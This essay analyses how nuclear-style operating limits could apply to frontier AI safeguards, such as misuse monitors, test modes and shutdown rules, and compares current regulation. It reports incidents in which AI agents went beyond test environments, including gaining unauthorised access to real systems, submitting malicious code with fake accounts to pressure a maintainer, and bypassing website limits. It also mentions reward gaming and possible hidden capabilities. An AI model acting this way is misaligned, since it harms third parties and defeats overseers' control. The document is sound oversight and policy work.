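Data on near misses and small incidents could help, and Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting it. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) stresses that incident databases are unrepresentative and that some possible events have no precedent. Researchers can also ask more experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected estimates of harm over five years from 272 experts. A larger panel reduces the effect of any one expert's unusual judgments, but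 it cannot remove an error that all the experts share.

### Is this asking too much of AI?

Nuclear risk estimates are uncertain too. The upper end of the 95% interval for the American meltdown rate is more than 200 times the lower end. Defenders of hazard-based limits can point to this uncertainty, but neither the pressure limit nor the boiling limit uses that rate. The nuclear example is therefore evidence that an industry can have good limits without knowing its total risk, but not that anyone can derive a good limit from such an uncertain estimate.

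When the NRC uses risk estimates to extend repair times, it relies mainly on differences between estimates, in which many errors cancel. AI developers could use ratios in a similar way. If restricting a model to vetted customers cuts attackers' access to a tenth, it also cuts the estimated damage to a tenth, whether the worldwide baseline is $100 billion or $1 trillion. Developers may therefore be able to use an unreliable risk model to choose between two ways of releasing an AI model, even if they can't use it to determine whether either is acceptable.

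A pessimistic bound could replace a full model. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who have long experience with safety-critical systems, observe that a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity are enough to keep a reactor core safe, without detailed monitoring of its interior. If engineers can define a region in which a system is safe, a fairly simple device can keep it there. Bloomfield and Rushby add that showing the region is safe still requires models valid for that purpose.

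For AI, such a bound works well when an attack has several necessary stages, because the attack's chance of success can't be higher than the chance at its hardest stage. Suppose that one stage is physical work that AI does not help with, and that only 1% of attackers who reach it get through. The overall chance is then at most 1%, however good the model is at everything else, and nobody needs to estimate the chances at the other stages.

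The analysts do have to be right about the 1%, and about there being no other way through. If attackers can choose among three independent routes, each with a 10% chance, and try them all, the chance of passing that stage is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

A developer can also use a bound if its model clearly lacks an ability that the attack requires, since the model then adds little to the risk. This argument worked when models were weak, but it no longer holds once a model passes the tests for that ability, as Anthropic found with biology.

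Pessimistic assumptions would make a limit much more restrictive for AI models than for nuclear plants. The NRC's pessimistic accident calculation uses allowances of 20% or less for power and decay heat, and plants can still pass it. An AI analyst who didn't know the chance of success and assumed 100% instead of 1% would multiply the estimated damage by 100. The estimate would be a valid upper bound, but almost any capable model would fail, so a limit based on it would amount to a ban.

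The best reply is that developers can check capability forecasts against measurements. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of being between 15 and 40. Less than two months later, a new model was measured at about 12 hours, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is close to her original figure, although it comes from different tasks.

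The trend also seems more reliable than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR may also have used stronger people on the harder tasks, and the effect of that possible bias remains untested.

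This is good enough for a rule like LCO 3.1.2, which makes operators investigate when a core does not behave as predicted. A developer could publish a forecast before training a model and set a tolerance of, say, a factor of 3 either way. If it predicted a horizon of 24 hours and measured 80, it would have to pause further training until it could explain the difference. It would have to do the same if it measured 7, since a model that does much worse than expected might be hiding what it can do. The factor of 3 would be a judgement, like the reactor's 1%, and experience would show whether it caused too many false alarms. The rule would catch a developer that no longer understood what it was building, though it would not measure how dangerous an 80-hour model is.

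## Can limits be set on AI safeguards instead?

A nuclear plant's operators can test whether a diesel generator starts without knowing how dangerous the reactor is. Most LCOs cover equipment that operators can test this way. An AI developer could similarly require its safeguards to work whenever a model is running, even if nobody can say how much harm the model would do without them. Writing out one such limit shows which parts would still need a hazard model.

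### A draft limit for misuse monitors

The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. It covers misuse monitors, which are programs that check users' requests and a model's answers for signs of forbidden use, such as an attempt to make a biological weapon, and alert staff when they find any. These programs are often AI models themselves.

| Part of the rule | Draft text |
|---|---|
| LCO | Two independent misuse monitors must be operable |
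| When it applies | While the developer serves the model to users |
| A. One monitor is inoperable | Restore it within 24 hours |
| B. Both monitors are inoperable | Restrict service to vetted customers within 1 hour |
| C. The developer misses a deadline in A or B | Suspend service within 6 hours |
| Surveillance requirement | Every 7 days, run 1,000 seeded cases past each monitor and confirm that it misses no more than 38 |

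Seeded cases are examples of forbidden use that the developer's staff write and mix into the traffic, so they know what the monitor should flag.

In this draft, a monitor is operable if it flags at least 95% of serious misuse, covers all the model's traffic, and delivers each alert within 15 minutes to someone who can block the account. Computing capacity, data feeds and staff count as support, as cooling water does for a pump. A monitor that flags everything correctly is therefore still inoperable if nobody is on shift to read its alerts. The developer must retest the monitors before releasing an updated model, because the earlier results came from a different system.

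The monitors are independent if no single fault can disable both. Two monitors built on the same AI model would probably miss many of the same cases, and two that share an alert system could both stop sending alerts if that system failed.

Suppose the staff test monitor A at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday. It flags 990 of the 1,000 seeded cases, but none of its alerts arrive, because a software update the previous Friday broke the alert system. Monitor A is inoperable, and the staff have until 10 a.m. on Wednesday to restore it.

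They also need to know whether monitor B has the same fault. (The draft should have set a deadline for this check, as the diesel rule does.) At 3 p.m. they discover that its alerts go through the same system. Both monitors are now out of service, so the developer has until 4 p.m. to restrict service to vetted customers. If it misses that deadline, it must suspend service by 10 p.m.

The developer restricts the service by the deadline, and by 8 p.m. the engineers have given monitor B its own alert system and retested it. The service can reopen to everyone, but the deadline for monitor A is unchanged. If A is still out at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, the developer must suspend service by 4 p.m., even though B is working.

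The developer has met every deadline, yet nobody received an alert from Friday until Tuesday evening. If a plant's diesel generator was broken all last week but the grid stayed up, there is nothing to look for afterward. An AI developer, however, can store the traffic from the outage and run the repaired monitor over it, and the draft should require this too. The search can't undo any harm, but it may identify the accounts responsible.

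Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that such searches can miss incidents. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found only in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

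### Which of the numbers have a reason behind them?

Redundancy explains the order of the deadlines. With one monitor out, the other still works, so the developer can reasonably have longer than when both are out. It also largely explains the ratio between the deadlines. Suppose users make 1,000 serious attempts at misuse a day, and each monitor independently misses 5% of them. Two monitors together miss 5% of 5%, or 2.5 attempts a day. One monitor alone misses 50, and with no monitors all 1,000 go unnoticed. The extra misses are then

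one monitor out for 24 hours: 50 − 2.5 = 47.5

both out for 1 hour: (1,000 − 2.5) ÷ 24 ≈ 42

The two deadlines in the draft therefore allow about the same number of extra misses. If each monitor misses a share *p* of attempts, the ratio that makes the misses exactly equal is

(1 − *p*²) ÷ (*p* − *p*²) = (1 + *p*) ÷ *p*

This ratio is 101 when *p* is 1%, 21 when it is 5%, and 11 when it is 10%. The number of attempts and the harm from each one cancel out, so a developer can calculate the ratio without a hazard model. The calculation assumes that misuse occurs at a steady rate and that nobody outside the company knows a monitor is down.

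Deadlines of 24 days and one day have the same ratio as deadlines of 24 hours and one hour, so the ratio doesn't determine how long the deadlines should be. Whether 48 missed attempts are tolerable depends on what they could lead to. If they are all clumsy phishing emails, the developer could probably take a week to make the repair, but if one of them might produce a dangerous pathogen, 24 hours seems far too long. Calculating suitable deadlines would require a hazard model.

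The alternative is to set limits by judgement, as the nuclear industry did when it allowed 72 hours to restore a diesel generator. A developer could start with its own repair records. If its engineers fix nearly every broken monitor within four hours, a 24-hour deadline mostly lets them take longer than they need.

The 95% detection rate is harder to justify. A plant's diesel generator must be ready within ten seconds because the analysis of a broken pipe includes that delay, but nobody has an equivalent analysis for a missed request. The developer could set the rate at whatever its monitors achieve when they are working well. A drop below that rate would then show that a monitor had got worse, but not whether it had been good enough before.

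The seven-day test interval is too long. With weekly tests, a hidden fault will last three and a half days on average before anybody finds it, much longer than the time allowed for repair. Plant operators avoid testing a diesel generator too often because each test causes wear. Software doesn't wear out, so the developer could run a few seeded cases every hour and cut the average to about 30 minutes, at least for faults as obvious as an alert system that has stopped working.

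Because the tests are cheap, developers can also use large samples. If a monitor flags all 59 test cases, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such cases. But a monitor that catches 98% would fail this test about 70% of the time, and these false alarms would soon frustrate the people who have to respond to them. With 1,000 cases and up to 38 misses allowed, the developer gets the same confidence, and the 98% monitor almost always passes.

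The same test can check whether the monitors fail independently. If they do, and each misses 5% of cases, both should miss about two or three of the 1,000. If the staff find 25 that both missed, the pair is letting through ten times as many as the calculation assumed. A single nuclear plant can't directly measure whether its diesels fail independently, because they fail too rarely.

However, a seeded case can only represent misuse that the staff have thought of. A diesel generator does much the same job in every test and every grid failure, but the people a monitor is meant to catch change what they do. The staff would therefore have to keep renewing the cases, preferably with help from outsiders. OpenAI used a related method to evaluate a monitor that can pause an AI agent during a long task and alert the user. It replayed a small set of cases from its own internal use, which at least came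 from real behaviour.

The strongest argument for limits on safeguards is that caution is less burdensome. A pessimistic limit on a model's abilities would rule out almost any capable model, but a pessimistic limit on its safeguards mainly requires more computing power and staff time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run them. A developer can accept that increase even for models that may turn out not to need monitoring.

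But a developer cannot use a limit on safeguards to decide whether to serve a model at all. If a single missed request could cause a catastrophe, the developer could keep both monitors operable, pass every test and still be taking an unacceptable risk. Someone has to judge the hazard at least roughly before relying on the monitors.

### How a safety case picks out the safeguards

The draft covers misuse monitors only because they make a simple example. At a nuclear plant, the safety analysis identifies which equipment needs an LCO. The closest AI equivalent of that analysis is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their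 frameworks.

A developer might claim that its model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the model lacks the necessary knowledge, the claim rests on tests of the model and would still be supported if every misuse monitor failed. If the model has that knowledge, the claim has to rest on safeguards such as refusal training, misuse monitors and customer identity checks. Each of these deserves an LCO, because the argument no longer holds if one of them stops working. A good safety case would therefore give a regulator a list of safeguards that need limits.

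Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think most AI safety cases are not good enough for this. They argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In safety engineering, engineers start by defining the system and identifying everything about it that could cause harm. They then remove each hazard if they can, reduce the risk if they can't, and record who has accepted whatever remains. They keep doing this for as long as the system exists.

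AI safety cases tend to start with a few catastrophic outcomes and then assess whether tests of the finished model have found anything wrong. The paper contrasts this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, with tests as only one part of the evidence. It also objects to defining a hazard by the size of the disaster, because a badly specified goal can make an AI system misbehave in small ways or large ones, and it would be odd to call that goal a hazard only once it might cost billions of dollars. One published template claims that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

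These criticisms seem mostly right, and they matter particularly for limits, because a developer that misses a hazard will have no safeguard against it to write an LCO for. But the paper's own example is fairly thin. It analyses two hazardous events: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each, it lists controls during development, deployment and afterwards, but it doesn't specify how well any control must work or what should happen when one fails. Feakins and colleagues call setting such requirements among the most significant challenges for advanced AI, because there are no established standards to derive them from. Following the established method would therefore give a developer a better list of safeguards, but it wouldn't supply the 95%.

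They also oppose turning safety cases into fixed rules. Safety cases come from regulation that sets goals and lets each company argue for its own way of meeting them, and they are supposed to change as people learn more. LCOs for AI can still work alongside a changing safety case. An American plant's safety analysis supplies the reasoning, and the technical specifications turn parts of it into rules that a shift supervisor can apply at any hour. When the analysis changes, the company can request a change to the rules. Without rules already in place, the staff in the monitor example would have had to reargue the safety case while their alerts were down.

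### Which safeguards does each mode need?

A safety case written for the release of a model would not have covered the incidents of summer 2026, because they happened during tests. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents could hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one challenge in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally available models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

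In the worst case AISI (2026) reported, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI had reasons for removing the safeguards and for allowing internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions" to find out what they can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. A model with safeguards might refuse tasks it could do, and testers might miss what it could do with real tools and information if it had no internet access. The danger came mainly from combining the two choices, because a model without safeguards can do little harm in a sealed environment, and ordinary AI products have internet access with safeguards on.

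A nuclear plant handles this with modes, and operators check the requirements before changing modes. A similar scheme for AI might look like this, again only as an illustration.

| Mode | Misuse monitors | Isolation from the internet | Live monitor that can stop the model | Protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service to customers | Yes | No | Yes, if the model uses tools | Yes |
| Use by the developer's own staff | No | No | Yes, if the model uses tools | Yes |
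| Ability tests with safeguards off | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training with tools | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights in storage | No | No | No | Yes |

Under this scheme, AISI could not have run its July test as it did. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets a similar default for Anthropic and for everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Cyber tests should run in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. That ability would replace the sealed environment as a safeguard, much as an LCO may let operators continue if they take a compensating measure.

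A live monitor would have helped in July. Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted AISI's technical report on his blog, reports 19 instances of the activity from 25 to 28 July, across 122 attempts at two challenges. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI quickly declared an incident and ended the tests once it had detected the activity. By then the activity had gone on for days. Anthropic's newer monitor for cyber tests blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This works like a reactor trip, and an LCO would require the monitor to be working before the test began.

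Anthropic's own incidents had a different cause. Its testing partner meant to keep the models off the internet, but a configuration error left them connected, even though the models had been told they had no connection. The same partner built the tests in which all four incidents occurred. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration.

The testers lacked a surveillance requirement. A better rule against internet access would not have helped, because nobody was trying to break the rule. Anthropic now wants them to verify the configuration before every test and to have the model look for gaps under close supervision. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the exercise. As with the closed valves at Three Mile Island, testing put the system in an unusual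 state that nobody checked afterwards.

These incidents also show why it helps to set limits on safeguards without waiting for an estimate of the hazard. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, while Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of AISI's 43 runs. The two counts use different definitions and come from different tests, but taken at face value the rates differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. In June, an analyst could have defended almost any estimate of how often a model would misbehave in a cyber test. A sealed environment is a sensible requirement at either rate. AISI says test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

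Drawing the line between modes is still difficult. Anthropic's August rules covered cyber tests, where the danger seemed greatest. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on other sites, some of them belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and much less serious than those of the cyber incidents. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations in general.

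This was a sensible correction, because the hazard came from what the model could reach, not from the subject of the test. However, some abilities are hard to measure without the web. The correction also doesn't cover the company's own use of Claude, which produced some of the October cases. Staff often need the model to go online for that work, so the developer has to depend on monitors.

OpenAI already has something like a mode table. Before August, it mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and its largest training runs, and did not cover every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, in addition to its wider monitoring of Astra. OpenAI has also tried to design its networks so that a break-in at one point does not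 by itself open a route to the internet, which resembles the nuclear requirement to withstand a single failure.

OpenAI can apply the test "at least as capable as Sol" by comparing a new model with an old one, which is much easier than estimating how much harm either could do. The company could still misjudge a model about as capable as Sol, but erring on the side of caution would only mean some extra monitoring.

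OpenAI's August account doesn't say how long a run may continue if the monitor breaks down. The 30-minute rule applies when staff cannot explain an alarm, so it depends on a working monitor. A monitor may be silent because nothing is wrong or because it has failed, and the draft LCO is meant for the second case.

### What would it mean to shut down?

When operators miss a deadline, the specifications require them to put the plant in a state where it needs less equipment to stay safe. The final step in the draft AI rule is to suspend service, but a developer that stops serving a model to customers can still train, use and store it.

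Suspending service at short notice is at least feasible. In June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns that someone had found a way around the models' security features. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026) reports that the directive arrived on a Friday and that Anthropic had suspended the models for all users by that night. Anthropic claimed it had no other way to comply. This suggests that six hours is a realistic limit for suspending service, but one hour may not be realistic for *restricting* it. A developer can limit a model to vetted customers at short notice only if it has already vetted them and built a way to separate them from everyone else.

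Developers can also stop training. In mid-August, after its two-week pause, OpenAI still had its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic halted its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Unlike reactor operators, developers can also return to an earlier version, because they save copies of a model as they train it. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that both companies were pausing some training and releases but that neither was stopping altogether.

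Internal use is the hardest to classify. A developer worried about a model might keep it for its own staff, which prevents misuse by customers. But the staff may give it access to the company's code, computers and research, including research on the next model. OpenAI wrote in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The summer's incidents support this, since none required a public release. A rule should therefore treat internal use as a separate mode with its own dangers, not as a shutdown.

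Stopping everything at once could also do harm. Just as a reactor that has shut down still needs power for its pumps, an AI company may still need the models that act as its monitors. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so an order to turn off every model might turn off those defences too. OpenAI made a related choice in August when it moved workloads to its more secure systems and gave priority to workloads for safety and alignment research. The rules for the last stage of a shutdown would have to list what stays on, as the nuclear specifications do for cold shutdown.

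The weights still exist when every computer is idle, somewhat as fuel remains in a reactor that has shut down. Unlike the fuel's decay heat, however, a stored model's capabilities do not fade with time. Protection of the weights is therefore the only safeguard that the illustrative table requires in every mode. If it fails, the developer cannot avoid the requirement by moving to a safer mode, only by deleting the model. The required action would have to be something like disconnecting the storage from every network until engineers have repaired the protection.

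That works only while the developer holds every copy. Once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, whoever runs a copy decides which monitors to use, if any. The developer can't recall those copies, and suspending its own service doesn't affect them. For a model with published weights, a limit on misuse monitors would have nothing to apply to after release, so any conditions would have to be met beforehand. The developer would then have to judge what the model could do without safeguards, which is the hazard measurement that limits on safeguards were supposed to avoid.

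## Who can change or waive the limits, and what follows a breach?

A developer that adopted the draft rule for misuse monitors could also rewrite it, perhaps on the same afternoon that both monitors failed. An American nuclear operator can't change its limits on its own, because they are part of its licence and only the NRC can amend a licence. This restriction may matter as much as how well the limits are set, since a company is most tempted to relax a limit when keeping to it is about to cost money.

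### How an operator changes a limit

To change a specification, an operator applies to the NRC for a licence amendment and explains why the plant would still be safe. The NRC normally publishes a notice of the application. Under its long-standing procedure, people then have 30 days to comment and 60 days to request a hearing. They get a hearing only if the change could affect them and they raise a specific dispute.

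The agency doesn't always wait for the hearing. It can issue the amendment first if the answer to all three of these questions is no:

1. Would the change significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident that the operator has already analysed?
2. Would it make a new kind of accident possible?
3. Would it significantly reduce a margin of safety?

In an emergency, when a plant would otherwise have to shut down, the NRC can skip the comment period too. According to the eCFR, it can also start the process itself to bring an old licence's specifications up to the scope of those in a new licence.

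Marvin Lewis, who wrote to the NRC from Philadelphia in 1994, feared that this procedure would no longer apply to limits that operators moved out of their licences. Three of the 29 people who had commented on the interim policy opposed it, mainly because they thought the relocated requirements would be "less enforceable". In the policy statement that Grimes sent to Lewis, the NRC conceded that the other documents were not directly enforceable in the way technical specifications are, but said that weaker control suited less important requirements. Where a requirement had no obvious document to move to, the NRC would consider case by case whether it needed an enforceable control.

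That only partly answers Lewis. When a change is too small to need the NRC's approval, the operator files no application, so the public has no notice to respond to. But applying the full procedure to every minor requirement had obscured the important ones, and the NRC kept the procedure for the limits that met its criteria.

### What follows a breach

Failing to meet an LCO becomes a violation when the operator misses a required action or its deadline. Most failures don't reach that point. If a diesel generator breaks and mechanics repair it within 72 hours, for example, the operator has done what the licence requires.

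Safety limits are stricter. An operator that exceeds one must shut down the reactor, notify the NRC, find the cause and record why its remedy should prevent a repeat. It must also wait for permission to restart.

Operators must also report less serious events. They must tell the NRC within four hours of starting a shutdown that the specifications require. They must send a written report within 60 days if they complete the shutdown, and in most cases if they have run the plant in a way the specifications prohibit. The NRC publishes these reports so other operators can learn from them.

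The NRC has traditionally stationed at least two inspectors at each plant, with free access to the site, so it doesn't rely only on what operators tell it. Their presence doesn't guarantee that problems are caught early, since Davis-Besse had resident inspectors while acid was eating through its reactor vessel head. In 2005 the NRC fined the plant's owner $5.45 million over the damage. Being unable to restart the reactor for two years almost certainly cost the owner far more, so the power to keep a plant shut is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

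### Waivers and emergencies

Following a limit exactly can do more harm than good. Suppose mechanics need 76 hours to repair a diesel generator, but the limit requires the plant to start shutting down after 72. The NRC can agree not to enforce the deadline for a short time if a shutdown would disturb the plant without making anyone safer. The operator must explain the problem, the risk and the precautions it will take. The NRC may still penalise whatever mistake caused the delay.

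In an emergency there may be no time to ask for permission. Section 50.54(x) of the NRC's regulations lets an operator depart from its licence if the action is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate alternative within the licence is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure, and the plant must report it as soon as practical, within an hour at most.

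The rules for plants that reprocess used fuel include a similar exception. An operator that exceeds a safety limit must take the corrective action in the specifications or shut down the process, unless doing so would further reduce the margin of safety. A rule like this could have helped the staff at Chernobyl, but only if someone had told them that an emergency shutdown could be dangerous.

### The British alternative

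In the UK, the operator writes its own limits, known as operating rules. *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets out how ONR inspectors should assess them. The operator must produce an adequate safety case that identifies every limit needed for safe operation. It must comply with all of them, including any that the safety case only implies, so it can't avoid a limit by not labelling it as one.

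Under the guide, operating rules should use quantities that staff can readily measure and avoid qualifiers such as "approximately". The guide gives the example of a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium. If analysts can show that four canisters are safe together but not five, the safety limit is four. Safety measures should keep the number to two or fewer, and the rule for normal work should allow only one, unless the work needs more.

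ONR also tells its inspectors to look for long-standing "temporary" rules and for rules that managers introduced without support from the safety case. A breach does not automatically lead to prosecution. ONR considers the hazard, how far the operator lost control and how much the operator was to blame.

British nuclear operators write their own rules, and they have generally chosen American-style technical specifications, starting with Sizewell B. So this freedom hasn't made the rules vague. Operators have to satisfy a regulator that understands the safety case and can order a plant to shut down.

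### Anthropic's promise to pause

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced that promise with separate lists of what the company planned to do itself and what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

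Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. Its ambiguous capability thresholds had done little to persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards that later models would need. For example, the research organisation RAND described the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining those safeguards in a way that was easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

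The new policy still has some commitments to delay, which depend on competitors. "Highly capable" here means past Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
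| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, with delays if necessary |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

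The last row covers every situation outside the three in the policy, and it seems the most likely to apply. The commitments in the rows above require good evidence about other companies' unreleased models and safeguards, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. By July, version 3.4 of the policy had added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help keep the company to its mission. This is a real check, but every step is inside the company's governance. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July. Some changes tightened it, such as a requirement that the trust approve outside reviewers, but others loosened it. In February, all staff with regular clearance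 were to see the full risk reports, but by July the policy guaranteed this for only 200 employees.

### Was it ever a promise?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the change, writing in a personal capacity as an Anthropic employee. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. On this view, the policy was a plan that people had mistaken for a binding promise.

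A commenter on the post objected that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. Both accounts can be true, since the written policy allowed revisions but people outside the company relied on what the staff told them. A commitment that lapses when competitors don't copy it gives those people much less assurance than it appears to.

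*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously sided with Anthropic. It argued that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company would not keep. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

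The public goals that replaced some of the hard commitments have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, the company met its goal of matching its bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks. A goal can be useful without legal force, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The company said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the company had also recently held back new models until its misuse classifiers were good enough.

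These delays are evidence for Karnofsky's side, because the company accepted real costs when no rule forced it to. But only Anthropic can decide in January whether it has made enough progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to that conclusion.

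### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold determines which developers have extra duties, but it doesn't determine which models are too dangerous. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice write their own criteria for acceptable risk and agree not to proceed with a model that fails them.

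The code also sets deadlines for a first report on serious incidents. Developers have two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten after a death, and 15 after other serious harm.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict or withdraw them from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, wrote that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had broken out of test environments. The case may depend on whether the law covers such tests. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption excludes them.

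California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework with their own thresholds and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a model.

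GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains why SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state ways to check their claims. Acting too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed. The evidence SB 53 produces should help legislators write better rules later.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with laws on safety frameworks and incident reports.

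No equivalent federal law exists for AI. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legal requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

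| Regime | Who sets the danger threshold | Reporting deadline | Largest penalty | Who outside can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor licence | Operator proposes, NRC approves | Hours for urgent events, 60 days for a written report | Over $300,000 per violation per day | NRC |
| UK operating rules | Operator writes, ONR assesses | Set in the operator's own arrangements | Decided by a court | ONR |
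| EU AI Act and code | Developer | 2 to 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15 million | European Commission, for models on the EU market |
| California SB 53 | Developer | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Nobody under this law |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Nobody under this law |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | None for incidents | None | Nobody |

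The American government can still stop a model by other means. Its June 2026 directive on foreign access led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone within a day. That was likely faster than any procedure in the table would be, but the directive responded to one suspected flaw, and no published limit specified in advance what would trigger it.

### Precise rules or binding principles?

The fines under the state laws are small for the companies involved. A $1 million fine equals about 17 hours of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that California's main duties cover, and about ten minutes for one with $50 billion. The EU's 3% fine equals 11 days of revenue for a company of almost any size, and being forced to withdraw a model could cost much more.

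SB 53 also makes precise frameworks easier to violate, because a developer breaks the law by breaking its own framework. A company that promises to repair a monitor within 24 hours can miss the deadline, whereas one that promises "timely" repairs can usually argue that it complied. Anthropic and OpenAI both cover their legal duties in documents separate from their main safety policies. This is reasonable, since the laws define risks in their own terms, but it means that a company's most ambitious public commitments may not be the ones a court can enforce.

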